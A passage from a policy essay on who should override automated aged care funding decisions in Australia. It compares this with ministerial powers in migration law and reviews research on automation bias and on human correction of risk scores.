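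The shortage comes as much from the officials' limited time as from their small number, because choosing people by rank tends to select those with the least time to spare. Six people working 38 hours a week only on corrections would have 10,488 hours a year, more than 50 senior officials who each gave four hours a week.

A larger group of delegates would also disagree more often, and a department that reserved the override to keep decisions consistent would object. To reduce these disagreements, the senior official could use the 184 hours to re-examine one in every 50 of the delegates' 9,200 decisions and issue guidance where their views differed.

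### Screening without deciding

An office-holder who cannot delegate has three main ways to cope after *Davis*. One is to have staff summarise every request, as the minister's 2009 instructions required for first requests. Staff prepared full submissions on the cases they thought exceptional and listed the others on a schedule with short summaries, so the minister could still ask to consider any of them. The High Court of Australia saw no similar problem with this arrangement.

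In the example above, the senior official could get through all 1,000 requests by spending 11 minutes on each. That might be enough time to confirm that somebody had scored 40 points and been assigned the wrong level, but hardly enough to judge whether dementia, poor balance and living alone made a woman unsafe at night. The official would have to rely on the summary, and its author could influence the result by not mentioning that she had twice left the stove on. The High Court noted that a minister's decision may be invalid if the minister missed an important fact because staff failed to mention it.

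Another way is to let staff apply a low threshold. The judges indicated that staff could ask whether there was a basis on which the minister *might* find a case exceptional. The minister would still decide whether it was. But staff who applied this test honestly would pass on many more cases than staff who asked whether they themselves were persuaded, and the queue would start to grow again.

The third way is to set fixed criteria that staff can check without judging the public interest. The High Court confirmed that the minister could make a decision in advance about a whole class of cases. The government chose this option in September 2025, when Tony Burke, as immigration minister, made the *Negative Personal Procedural Decision (Section 351)*. It covered requests that had arrived since the day of the *Davis* judgment and that no minister had yet decided whether to consider. Burke refused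 to consider a request if, for instance, the person had another visa application or appeal under way, or met none of 12 criteria that he had set the same day.

According to the law firm Emigrate Lawyers, officials now refer a new request only if it meets at least one listed criterion. Women's Legal Service Queensland says the criteria include being an immediate family member of a child whom Australia has a duty to protect, and being unable to return home because the authorities there will not cooperate. Officials also hold back most repeat requests for two years after a minister refuses to intervene.

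The new criteria are consistent with *Davis*, because an official can check whether a person is a child's parent without deciding what the public interest requires. Their serious drawback is that a list can include only circumstances that somebody thought of beforehand, while the power exists for cases that the ordinary rules did not cover. The 2016 instructions allowed an official to recognise an unusual hardship. Under a fixed list, the case of a person with an equally serious but unlisted hardship may never reach the minister. The rule against fettering is of little help, because section 351 imposes no duty to consider anyone.

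The change also left people waiting. The department had closed Davis's first request in about three months, but a person whose request arrived in April 2023 and fell within Burke's decision waited more than two years to learn that no minister would consider it. That person could apply again under the new instructions. Applicants have little legal protection against such delays. In 2026 the Federal Court of Australia found that the minister had failed to use a different migration power, section 501BA, within a reasonable time, but a similar argument is harder to make under section 351 because nobody can compel the minister to use it.

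*Davis* would not apply in the same way to the aged care override, because the System Governor can delegate it. If staff will settle most requests anyway, the department could formally delegate the power to them. Each refusal would then come from an identifiable delegate with legal authority to make it, and the department could count and audit the refusals. Under the government's planned escalation route, by contrast, a clinical delegate who declines to refer a case will leave the level unchanged without deciding whether to override it.

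### Is the scarcity deliberate?

Defenders of a reserved override can reply that a legislature chooses a single office-holder to keep exceptions rare and to let the public know whom to hold responsible. If it wanted thousands of corrections, it would hire people to make them. If any official could depart from the rules, applicants would keep asking until they found a sympathetic one, and the rules would gradually lose their force. Burke used part of this argument when he cited the exceptional nature of the minister's powers as a reason for refusing to consider requests.

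The migration figures support the claim that reservation can limit exceptions. In the four years to June 2021, ministers received 3,842 requests under sections 351 and 417 and intervened 409 times, about once for every nine requests. But how often ministers intervened varied widely. Interventions fell from 243 to 51 in a single year, while requests fell by only about a quarter. In five months of 2025, ministers intervened 157 times, almost as often as in the three years from July 2018 to June 2021.

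Some of this variation may reflect different kinds of cases, or a backlog that ministers cleared in one period. But a rule meant to keep exceptions rare should not produce such large swings unless applicants' circumstances change as much. When one person holds a broad power, the number of exceptions depends heavily on that person's views and workload, so an applicant with the same facts could easily have done better in one year than in the next.

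Reserving a power also doesn't guarantee that its holder will use it sparingly. Over the same four years, the Department of Home Affairs counted 2,150 interventions under section 195A, the personal power to grant visas to people in detention, against 3,796 requests and referrals, or more than one intervention for every two. The earlier figures are less reliable because staff compiled them by hand, and the total includes cases that officials may have put forward. Still, ministers evidently found time to use a personal power when the department brought them cases it wanted resolved.

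The claim that one person is answerable has less support. Several ministers can hold the section 351 power at once. Officials told Scarr that assistant ministers make many decisions and that officers discuss among themselves which minister should receive each case. When a senator asked for a breakdown by minister, the Department of Home Affairs replied that it did not record requests that way and could not break down interventions by minister either. Without those records, voters and members of Parliament cannot compare how different ministers used the power.

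Parliament receives the minister's reasons for each intervention, which is more than the Aged Care Act requires for an individual override. But section 351 requires a statement to Parliament only when the minister replaces a decision, and most requests end without an intervention. The public record therefore includes every case in which a minister was too generous, but none in which the minister never opened the file. A legislature that reserved a power so that somebody would answer for it would need to require reasons for refusals too, or at least a published count of the requests staff turned away.

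Keeping interventions rare is also easier to defend in migration than after an automated decision. Davis had already received decisions from an official and a tribunal before he asked the minister for a more favourable one. In aged care, an override may be the first human judgement of a person's level, so a policy of allowing few exceptions would limit how many people receive that judgement.

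## Can the people affected reach the override?

An override helps only those whose cases reach the official who holds it. The woman on level 3 would first have to learn that a program set her level, find out why, and discover that somebody can correct it. Then she would have to ask in time, and an official would have to look at her request. Even a good case could fail at any of these steps.

### Finding out that a program decided

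The aged care process makes it easy to overlook the program that sets a person's level of care. Healthed rejects a close comparison with Robodebt because Robodebt sent out debt notices with no human involved in the individual case, whereas an aged care assessor interviews the older person. The interview is an advantage, since the assessor can notice things that aren't in any database. But a woman who has spent up to three hours with a health professional will naturally assume that the assessor decided her level. She may then argue with the assessor, who can correct a wrong answer but can't change the level.

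The health department names the automated decisions in a public statement, but the people affected would have to know that the statement exists. According to Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, the Senate bill to restore the assessors' override would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used. The people affected are most likely to read that information in the notices.

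She also needs some idea of what to dispute. The Australian Human Rights Commission says people must get enough information to understand a decision and to have access to meaningful review. The scoring has been mostly secret, so applicants have had to guess. The full equations would be of little use to most of them. A copy of the assessor's recorded answers would help more, because she or her daughter could see at once that "walks safely" is wrong.

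### A right to ask and a power to intervene

Australian aged care law offers several ways to change a decision, but only some require anyone to respond. *Reviewing decisions*, a page in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's guide to aged care law, describes the right to a reconsideration. The person affected writes to the decision-maker explaining why they want a review, and a reviewer must then make a decision.

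According to the same page, a decision-maker may also review a decision on its own initiative, for example after learning something new, and must then tell the person in writing within 14 days. Both this review and the System Governor's override are discretionary, so the woman can write to suggest that an official use either one, but she can't insist.

The difference between asking for a reconsideration and asking for an override matters most when nobody replies. If a reviewer has not answered after 90 days, the decision counts as affirmed, and the person affected can appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal. If the System Governor ignores a letter about the override, there is no new decision to appeal, so that person is protected only if they have also asked for a reconsideration.

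The department's guide illustrates the right to review with an invented woman called Margaret, who is 78, lives alone and has a mild cognitive impairment. She received medium priority for home support but has since had several falls. She writes to the department with updated medical records and a letter from her doctor, and a reviewer raises her priority to high.

Margaret succeeds because she has new facts. The woman with 36 points may have none, because her assessor has already recorded that she has dementia and poor balance and lives alone. She has a right to an answer from a reviewer, but the reviewer would be bound by the same rules and would probably put her on level 3 again. An official with a broader override might be able to help her, but would have no duty to answer.

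### The man whose visa the computer cancelled

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes the case of a man, called Mr D in the report, who did almost everything an applicant could do. He was a foreign citizen living in Australia with his wife and two children. He had applied for a protection visa, which Australia grants to refugees, and held a bridging visa that let him stay and work in the meantime. The Department of Home Affairs refused the protection visa, so he appealed to what was then the Administrative Appeals Tribunal.

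The tribunal split the family's case between two of its divisions. One set aside the refusal of Mr D's application and sent the application back to the department to decide again. Three months later, the other sent his wife's application back too, and said it had no jurisdiction over Mr D's because the first division had already dealt with it.

The department recorded that the second division had no jurisdiction but left out the reason. In October 2023 that entry caused a program to cancel Mr D's bridging visa automatically, under a rule for people who had not lawfully applied for review, although he had done so and won. The program applied a fixed rule to an incomplete record and used no artificial intelligence.

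His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new bridging visa. The department told him to apply for one. It then rejected his application as invalid, saying he had no valid protection visa application pending, although the tribunal had just sent that application back. It rejected his second attempt because nobody had revoked the cancellation. The department could have revoked it itself and already had all the information it needed to see that it should.

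Mr D also complained several times. He and his wife explained that his employer had suspended him because he had no visa and that the family had no income. The department replied that a decision on an application could not be reviewed once made, and that he should stop complaining. It accepted his third application and granted the visa. By then the family had gone more than two months without its only income.

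The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the department had acted unlawfully and unreasonably. The department agreed to all six of his recommendations. It would apologise for the cancellation and the two rejected applications, tell Mr D how to claim compensation, and consider any claim quickly. It would also review how it records tribunal outcomes, why the correction took so long, and whether its safeguards for automated decisions were sufficient. In its reply, the department called the cause an "administrative error", which describes the incomplete record but doesn't explain why staff rejected two applications without opening the tribunal's decision.

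One complaint can't show how often this happens, and the Ombudsman published it because it went badly. But it does show that pointing out a clear mistake isn't always enough to get it corrected. Mr D knew about the decision, had a lawyer, held a document proving the mistake and asked repeatedly. One official could have checked it in a few minutes. A person with a vaguer complaint, such as a funding level that seems too low, has less chance of persuading an official to look.

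Compensation can be just as hard to find. When Anderson asked whether the department had considered paying Mr D, it replied that he had not applied and that its website had information about the scheme. Anderson thought an agency that knows it has caused hardship should tell the person about the scheme directly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* (2026) suggests the problem extends beyond one department and recommends changes to the policy guidance agencies follow.

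### Twenty-eight days to object

An older person has 28 days from receiving the notice to request a reconsideration. The guide page that presents Margaret's case doesn't mention this limit, so a reader who followed its example could miss the deadline.

Agencies have good reasons to set deadlines. Memories fade, health changes, and a reviewer who considers a request a year later may be judging a different situation. But 28 days is a short time for the woman to open and understand the letter, decide that level 3 is too low, get an appointment with her doctor, and write down her reasons. She might not know it is too low until the services start, which can be months after the notice.

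Advocates, such as those at the Older Persons Advocacy Network, can help people understand a notice and put their case. The Hindustan Times reported in April 2026 that requests to the network for information and advocacy had risen by 50 per cent in three months. An advocate can strengthen a weak letter, but is no more able than the applicant to make an official use a discretionary power.

Those least likely to ask probably include people with dementia, people who live alone, and people who speak little English or have no relative to make calls for them. Some who know about the right will be afraid to use it because, as far as they know, a reviewer who can make a new decision might choose a lower level. Others will be grateful to have received anything. No published figures break down aged care review requests by these characteristics, so the size of the gap is unknown. The welfare cancellations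 give some indication, since most of the people the employment department asked for more information had not supplied it by December 2025.

Missing the deadline may also affect whether people can use the government's planned route to the System Governor. People assessed in November 2025 will have been past their 28 days for about a year when the route opens in January 2027. CareVision reported in July 2026 that the eligibility criteria and timeframes were still undecided. Liao says the opposition's bill would give a right of reassessment to anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believes the algorithm got it wrong.

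### What happened to 989 requests

Liao reports that the department received 989 requests for review after the tool became mandatory in November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year. She describes this as nearly a sixfold rise. If the 989 requests arrived over about seven months, the monthly rate rose about tenfold, from 14 to 141.

The loss of the assessors' override is a plausible cause of the increase in requests, because assessors could previously raise a level before the person saw it. But a new Act, a new program and extensive news coverage came in the same months, and any of them could have prompted more requests.

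By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 requests. The outcomes Liao lists account for 541 of them.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for | 65 | 11% |

The review figures could support either side of the political argument. Reviewers decided 224 cases on their merits and changed 132 of those decisions, or 59 per cent, which might suggest that the tool is usually wrong. But those changes made up only 24 per cent of all 541 requests with a listed outcome. Both percentages are uncertain because another 65 requests have no listed outcome. If all 65 were changed decisions, the share of merits decisions changed would be 68 per cent, and if all were affirmed it would be 46 per cent.

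The people who requested a review were those with the strongest reason to think their result was wrong, so neither percentage is the algorithm's error rate for everyone it assessed. At the 2024–25 pace of about 200,000 assessments a year, there would be about 117,000 in seven months, so fewer than one person in a hundred requested a review.

A changed decision doesn't necessarily mean that the program made a mistake, either. Margaret's reviewer relied on updated records of her declining health, so the program may have been right on the day it ran. In other cases, the assessor may have entered a wrong answer. The figures may also include decisions that no program made.

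A low rate of changed decisions is weak evidence that the rules are good. If the rules placed everybody with dementia one level too low, reviewers who applied them would uphold every such decision, and the statistics would count those decisions as correct.

The withdrawals are the largest group and deserve more attention than they have received. Some people may have withdrawn because the department had already fixed the problem or arranged a new assessment. Others may have given up, moved into residential care or died. The 102 requests without legal standing are also unexplained. They may include relatives who were trying to do what the system expects of families but wrote in their own name, when the law gives the right to the person affected by the decision.

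The share of changed decisions also seems to have risen. Officials had earlier told the Senate that 24 of the first 181 completed reviews, or 13 per cent, changed the decision. If both counts cover the same reviews, 108 of the next 425 did, or 25 per cent. Withdrawn and invalid requests are quick to close and would tend to come first, so a higher proportion of the 383 requests still open in June may succeed.

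### How many people appeal elsewhere

KFF, an American health policy research organisation, studied Medicare Advantage, the private health insurance plans that cover many Americans aged 65 and over. In *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025), it found that insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the denials, and 81.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

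That means about 306,000 successful appeals and 2.8 million denials that nobody challenged. The unchallenged denials were probably correct more often, since doctors tend to appeal when they expect to win. But if only a quarter of them were wrong, that would still be about 700,000 mistakes, more than twice as many as the appeals corrected.

Appeals are rarer still in the individual insurance plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025), customers appealed fewer than 1 per cent of denied claims, and insurers upheld 56 per cent of the denials on appeal. Some of the denials that go unappealed are harmless to the patient. A claim can be denied because a hospital sent it twice or left out a code, and the patient may never owe anything.

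These figures show that most people don't appeal even when appeals usually succeed, so an agency can learn very little from a small number of requests about how many decisions are wrong. The figures aren't specific to automated decisions, however. KFF's data don't separate denials produced by software from those made by people, and Medicare Advantage rules require a health professional to review a denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it.

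### Waiting for the answer

How much the wait harms the woman depends on what the program got wrong. If she asks for a review on the last permitted day and the reviewer takes the full 90 days, she gets her answer 118 days after the notice. If she has medium priority and keeps her place in the queue, she would wait longer than that for funding anyway, so a mistake in her level would do her little harm.

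A mistake in priority is different because the applicant is harmed by waiting. Someone who should have been rated urgent, and so funded within a month, could wait three months for the review alone. HeadTopics reports that more than 6,400 older Australians died while waiting for Support at Home funding. Those deaths reflect the applicants' age and the length of the queue, and nobody has shown that wrong priorities caused them, but they show that some applicants have little time to pursue a correction.

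The government stopped relying on individual requests for one illness, motor neurone disease. On 3 June 2026 it announced a priority pathway for people with the disease, after the tool had repeatedly failed to recognise how quickly they were deteriorating, according to Liao. Some of them could lose the ability to speak or write in the time a review takes.

A person whose health has worsened can also seek a new assessment under a separate provision, section 64 of the Aged Care Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). This avoids arguing about the old result but may mean joining another queue. The Australian National Audit Office counted about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals.

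### Should officials concentrate on the people who ask?

Officials have good reason to choose which files to review based on requests, since their time is limited and most people have no complaint. If 5 per cent of decisions are wrong, as the earlier calculation assumed, an official who checks files at random finds, on average, one mistake in every 20. Of the finalised aged care reviews, 22 per cent ended in a changed decision, as did 59 per cent of those decided on the merits. An hour spent on requests is therefore likely to help several times as many people as an hour spent on random files. Requests also bring information that the file lacks, such as Margaret's letter from her doctor.

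Some economists go further and argue that a little inconvenience is useful, because people with weak claims won't bother to apply. Alatas, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues tested this in *Self-Targeting* (2016), using a cash programme for poor households in Indonesia. In some villages the government screened households automatically, and in others people had to travel to a site and apply. Recipients were poorer in the villages that required an application, largely because better-off households didn't apply.

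Deshpande and Li found the opposite effect in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), which studied the closure of local US Social Security Administration offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10 per cent, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16 per cent. The closures therefore deterred many people who would have qualified, especially those with little education.

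Aged care looks more like the American case than the Indonesian one. In Indonesia, richer households stood to lose more from a day spent applying than they were likely to gain. In aged care, dementia, isolation and exhaustion increase a person's need for help and make it harder to write a reasoned letter within 28 days. Selecting cases by request will therefore miss some of the people whose levels are most seriously wrong.

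The department could keep the advantages of the filter by letting other people start the process. An assessor who disagrees with a result could record a request on the spot, with the older person's consent, and a relative or advocate could do it by phone. The government's planned route partly does this by letting clinical delegates refer cases, but the applicant also needs a way to start a request when the delegate sees no problem. Making requests easier would increase their number. If it rose from 1,000 to 5,000 a year and each request took an hour, the department would need 28 officials spending four hours a week each, or about three people working on corrections full time. That is a small expense for a program that can spend tens of thousands of dollars a year on one person.

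## Who corrects better, a senior official or a front-line assessor?

If the woman's request reaches someone who can change her level, whether she ends up on the right one depends on how well that person judges her case. Her assessor knows her from the interview, while a senior official could compare her file with hundreds of others.

Most research on this subject concerns programs that advise a human decision-maker. A judge who ignores a risk score is not overriding it in the legal sense, because there is no automated decision to replace. But the judge still has to work out whether the program is wrong, as an assessor or a senior official would.

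### What each of them can see

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on judges and risk scores. They describe what a program and a person have to go on with two formulas:

program's prediction = f(X)

person's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

X is the recorded information about someone, such as their age and past convictions. U is information available to a person but not to the program. ε is noise, meaning cues that attract attention but predict little, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's tiredness. The functions f and g are how the program and the person turn this information into a prediction.

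For the woman on level 3, X is her answers in the IAT. U includes the two times she left the stove on, because the assessor's notes don't affect her level. The noise might include how much the assessor likes her, or how well her daughter argues. The assessor is exposed to all three. The senior official sees X and whatever part of U somebody wrote down, but is exposed to less of the noise. Nobody has measured whether losing some of U in exchange for less noise makes aged care decisions better or worse.

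An assessor is also better able to notice a wrong entry. If the form says the woman walks safely, a senior official has no reason to doubt it, whereas the assessor may have watched her hold on to the furniture. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives data errors and unusual facts about a case as reasons to let a person override a rule. The assessor's advantage is smaller in the quarter or so of assessments done by phone.

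People may use less of the information they see than they think they do. The same paper describes a 2001 study by Dhami and Ayton showing that a simple decision tree with a few cues could accurately model UK judges' bail decisions. If assessors decide similarly, some of what they learn in an interview never affects their judgement.

The senior official's main advantage is having a wider range of cases to compare. Someone who reads files from the whole country learns what level 4 usually looks like, while an assessor mostly knows local cases. The department could give assessors part of that knowledge by circulating anonymised examples, but it would be much harder to give a senior official the impression an assessor gets from seeing the woman at home.

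### Sympathy, budgets and blame

An assessor has to face the person who will go without help and doesn't pay for the extra care, so sympathy tends to push levels up. A senior official can refuse the woman by letter and has a national budget to protect, which tends to hold levels down. Local habits probably influence assessors too, given how much the share of top-level packages once varied between jurisdictions.

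Both the senior official and the assessor also have a reason to leave the level unchanged. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studied bail judges who received a program's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 40 per cent. This may be because judges who follow the recommendation expect less blame if the decision turns out badly. An official who leaves the woman on level 3 is similarly protected if she falls at night, but one who moves her to level 4 has no such protection if an auditor later finds the increase unjustified. The fear of blame is probably stronger for the holder of a reserved override than for an assessor, because each exception is rare and easy to trace.

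Davy, in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, attributes assessors' complaint of feeling "handcuffed" partly to the program's appearance of objectivity, which makes professional judgement look like bias. That pressure would remain even if assessors regained the legal power to override. An assessor who has to explain why she disagrees with a neutral-looking number may decide that overriding it isn't worth the trouble.

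### Do people defer to programs too much?

Automation bias is undue deference to a program's output. An assessor who knew about the stove but accepted level 3 without question would show this bias, as would an official who never opened the woman's file because the program had not flagged it.

Selective adherence means following a program when its output fits what one already believes. An official who thinks families exaggerate might check a high level carefully but accept a low one at once.

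In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue that research on AI in government has to take such biases seriously. They tested for both in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

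In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed the algorithm no more readily than they followed the expert. The second experiment did find selective adherence, meaning that participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

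In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither bias. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, that alertness may fade. The design also can't detect people who defer too much to both algorithms and experts.

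In a smaller survey experiment, 124 street-level police officers did not defer to an algorithm either, but they were likely to trust it selectively when it confirmed their own view.

Newer work suggests that earlier studies exaggerated automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. When experts did tasks close to their normal work, the evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent.

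People who defer less to an algorithm don't always decide better. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. They also found that people's preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than someone else's. By analogy, an assessor may hold on too firmly to her own level 4, while a senior official who compares the assessor's opinion with the program's output may side with the program too easily.

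### Call workers who received wrong scores

Some of the best field evidence on front-line staff comes from a software fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. A statistical model trained on past cases gives most reports a score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will enter care is 18 or more, the software marks the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without investigating.

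After the county introduced the model in August 2016, the fault gave it wrong data, often by recording a zero where a family had a history. Some of the scores workers saw were therefore too high or too low. The researchers, who analysed 11,802 reports, could later calculate what the scores should have been.

The workers treated reports with the same displayed score differently, which they would not have done if they had followed the screen blindly. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the reports whose correct score was higher, but only around 30 per cent of the others. Their suspicions were often justified. After visiting the families, investigators opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15 per cent of the others with displayed scores in that range.

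The workers were worse at recognising scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports marked as mandatory and 57 per cent of those the software had marked by mistake. They closed the other 43 per cent, although each closure required a supervisor's approval. Investigating the 57 per cent wasn't necessarily wrong, because a caller can give good reasons to investigate a family with a low score.

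This is encouraging for the woman on level 3, who complains that the program put her too low. But the call workers could still look up the correct records, and they had made these decisions without a score before they had the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both conditions helped. Only assessors who worked before November 2025 have used their own judgement to change a level, so the longer the ban lasts, the fewer assessors will have that experience.

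### Judges who departed from risk scores

Evidence on judges is less encouraging. American courts use statistical tools to estimate, for example, whether a defendant will miss a court date, and judges can ignore the result. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured what happened when they did. Because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if free, the researchers estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the tool had chosen whom to release, at the same release rate as each judge.

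Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the program when they departed from it, and most of the judges chose no better than chance. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the average gap at 2.4 percentage points, or 24 more people committing misconduct for every 1,000 released. The 90 per cent is a share of judges, not of individual departures.

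The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the program on both accuracy and fairness, according to *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They seem to have used more of the relevant information that the program lacked, and to have reacted less strongly to striking events. In the formula's terms, they were better at telling U from ε. The study covered 62 judges, so this group was only about six people.

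Judges also disagree with programs unevenly. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a bail tool in Kentucky that did not increase releases overall. The racial gap in releases widened because judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. In Virginia, judges varied widely in whether they followed such tools. The Allegheny County study, by contrast, found no significant change in racial disparities after the county introduced its model. Overrides can add bias to a program's results or leave existing gaps largely unchanged, and an agency can't tell which without checking.

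These findings don't transfer directly to aged care. A court can later see whether a defendant appeared, but no later event proves that level 4 was right for the woman. The right level also depends on how much help the public is willing to fund, which isn't a prediction. The courts' tools are based on records of what past defendants did, whereas the IAT is based largely on experts' estimates of how much support people need.

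Even so, the results give reason to doubt that professionals know when to overrule a program, because pretrial tools are not very accurate themselves. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review in which six of these tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Can an override make a bad tool look acceptable?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) thinks that governments rely far too much on people to catch a program's mistakes. Of the 41 policy documents he examined from around the world, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful".

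His argument has two steps. He first reviews research on how people use algorithms and concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. They follow bad advice, reject good advice, and give extra weight to whatever the program emphasises. London police officers, for instance, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explaining a program's output doesn't solve the problem, and sometimes leads people to trust wrong answers more.

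He concludes from this that an ineffective safeguard does harm, because it makes a faulty program look safe enough to use. If officials often need to override a program, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it. He also thinks that human oversight shifts blame from the leaders who chose the program to the staff who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed a poor investigation.

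Green's argument counts against both ways of allocating the aged care override. A minister could use a reserved override to reassure the public that a human has the final say, even though that person would see very few cases. If assessors held the power, the department could blame them for every wrong level they failed to change. A reserved override at least leaves responsibility with the office that runs the program.

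His first step now looks too sweeping. He treats the Allegheny County study as an exception, but the 2025 survey suggests that professionals doing their own jobs resist automation bias better than the online workers in many experiments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who reviewed research up to 2025, are more cautious than Green about judges. They find that judges often depart from the tools, but that there is limited evidence on when this improves or worsens decisions.

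Improving a program takes time, and people receive wrong decisions in the meantime. Any changes that follow the independent review of the aged care algorithm are still some way off. Until then, an imperfect override may be the quickest way to correct the woman's level, even if it also reduces some of the pressure on the department to fix the tool.

Green wants an agency to publish a justification for using a program, including evidence that any human oversight works, and to get democratic approval before the program starts. If a decision needs little discretion and the program is trustworthy, he would rely mostly on the program, and he warns that too much human involvement could make results worse. He would leave a decision entirely to people if it needs a lot of discretion and nobody has shown that the program is trustworthy.

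The department and its critics would place aged care at opposite ends of that scale. The department could point to its trials and to its rules, which leave little room for discretion. Its critics could reply that judging an old person's needs takes discretion regardless of the rules, and that no independent clinical evaluation has shown the tool to be accurate. On the critics' view, Green's approach would require a person to set the level from the start, rather than only override the tool.

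### Does rank make a difference?

None of these experiments and field studies had senior and junior officials judge the same cases. In Allegheny County, supervisors approved some of the call workers' departures from the score, but the researchers did not compare the two groups' judgement. The results therefore can't show whether a higher grade makes an official better or worse at correcting a program.

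A senior official is usually more exposed to public criticism than a front-line assessor, but has less time for each case. These differences may have opposite effects on how much the official relies on a program. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which accountability to other people reduced automation bias, while time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on programs.

The bail judges held broadly similar posts but differed greatly in how well they corrected the program, so grade can hardly explain the difference. This gives some support to choosing correctors by competence, as laws such as California's do, although the judges were all qualified too. An agency that wanted good correctors would have to test how well people do the task.

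The department could run the missing comparison at modest cost. It could take 200 cases in which an assessor disagreed with the tool and ask a senior official to choose a level from each file. Independent clinicians would visit the same people and choose a level without knowing what anyone else had chosen. The department could then see whether the assessors or the senior official came closer to the clinicians' choices. The clinicians would first have to agree on what each level is meant to provide, which the department needs to settle anyway.

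### A front-line override with checks

Since an assessor knows the person and a senior official can compare cases, the department could let assessors override automated decisions and have senior officials supervise the overrides rather than make them. Assessors would give written reasons, a second reader would approve large changes, and the department would publish how often each organisation used the power.

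Nobody has shown that this combination works. Green lists written reasons and supervisors' approval among the methods that researchers still need to evaluate. The Allegheny County study shows only that staff kept correcting wrong scores when they had to ask a supervisor first.

Checks also discourage some good corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The written reasons should therefore be short, perhaps two sentences stating which fact the tool missed. The aged care software already asks for a reason when an assessor changes a home support level.

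The second reader would cost little if the threshold were sensible. Suppose assessors changed 10 per cent of 200,000 results a year, and one change in ten moved somebody by two levels or more. At half an hour each, reviewing the 2,000 large changes would take 1,000 hours, less than one person's working year. Reviewing all 20,000 would take about six people. The extra funding would be a far larger expense, between 106 and 400 million dollars a year if every change raised a person by one level.

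That bill is the best argument for close monitoring. Part of it would pay for care that people should have had from the start, but part might pay for increases that assessors granted out of sympathy. To estimate how much went to each, the department could have a second assessor visit a random sample of people whose level had changed, without telling that assessor about the change. At three hours each, 500 visits would take 1,500 hours, again less than one person's working year.

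The order in which people see information also matters. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. The IAT could prompt the assessor to enter a level before it displays its own, which would take a few seconds. Second readers could also enter a level before seeing the assessor's choice, so that they don't simply agree with a colleague.

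Publishing override rates would address part of the department's concern about consistency. If assessors in one region raised levels three times as often as those elsewhere for people with similar answers, the department could re-examine those cases and retrain the assessors if necessary. It would need to break the figures down by language, Indigenous status and whether the person had a relative present, because people can disagree with a program more readily for some groups than for others, as the judges in Kentucky did.

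The figures could also do harm if assessment organisations thought the department wanted them low. An organisation that feared losing its contract might tell its assessors not to change the levels. The department would therefore have to question organisations that almost never used the override as well as those that used it often.

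## Does correcting single cases reveal systemic errors?

An assessor or senior official who moves the woman from level 3 to level 4 has corrected one decision. A systemic error is a fault in the rules, code, data or legal basis that produces wrong decisions across a class of cases. If such an error put her on the wrong level, it put other people on the wrong level too. Correcting her level helps them only if somebody looks for the fault and removes it.

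### Ten requests from two thousand people

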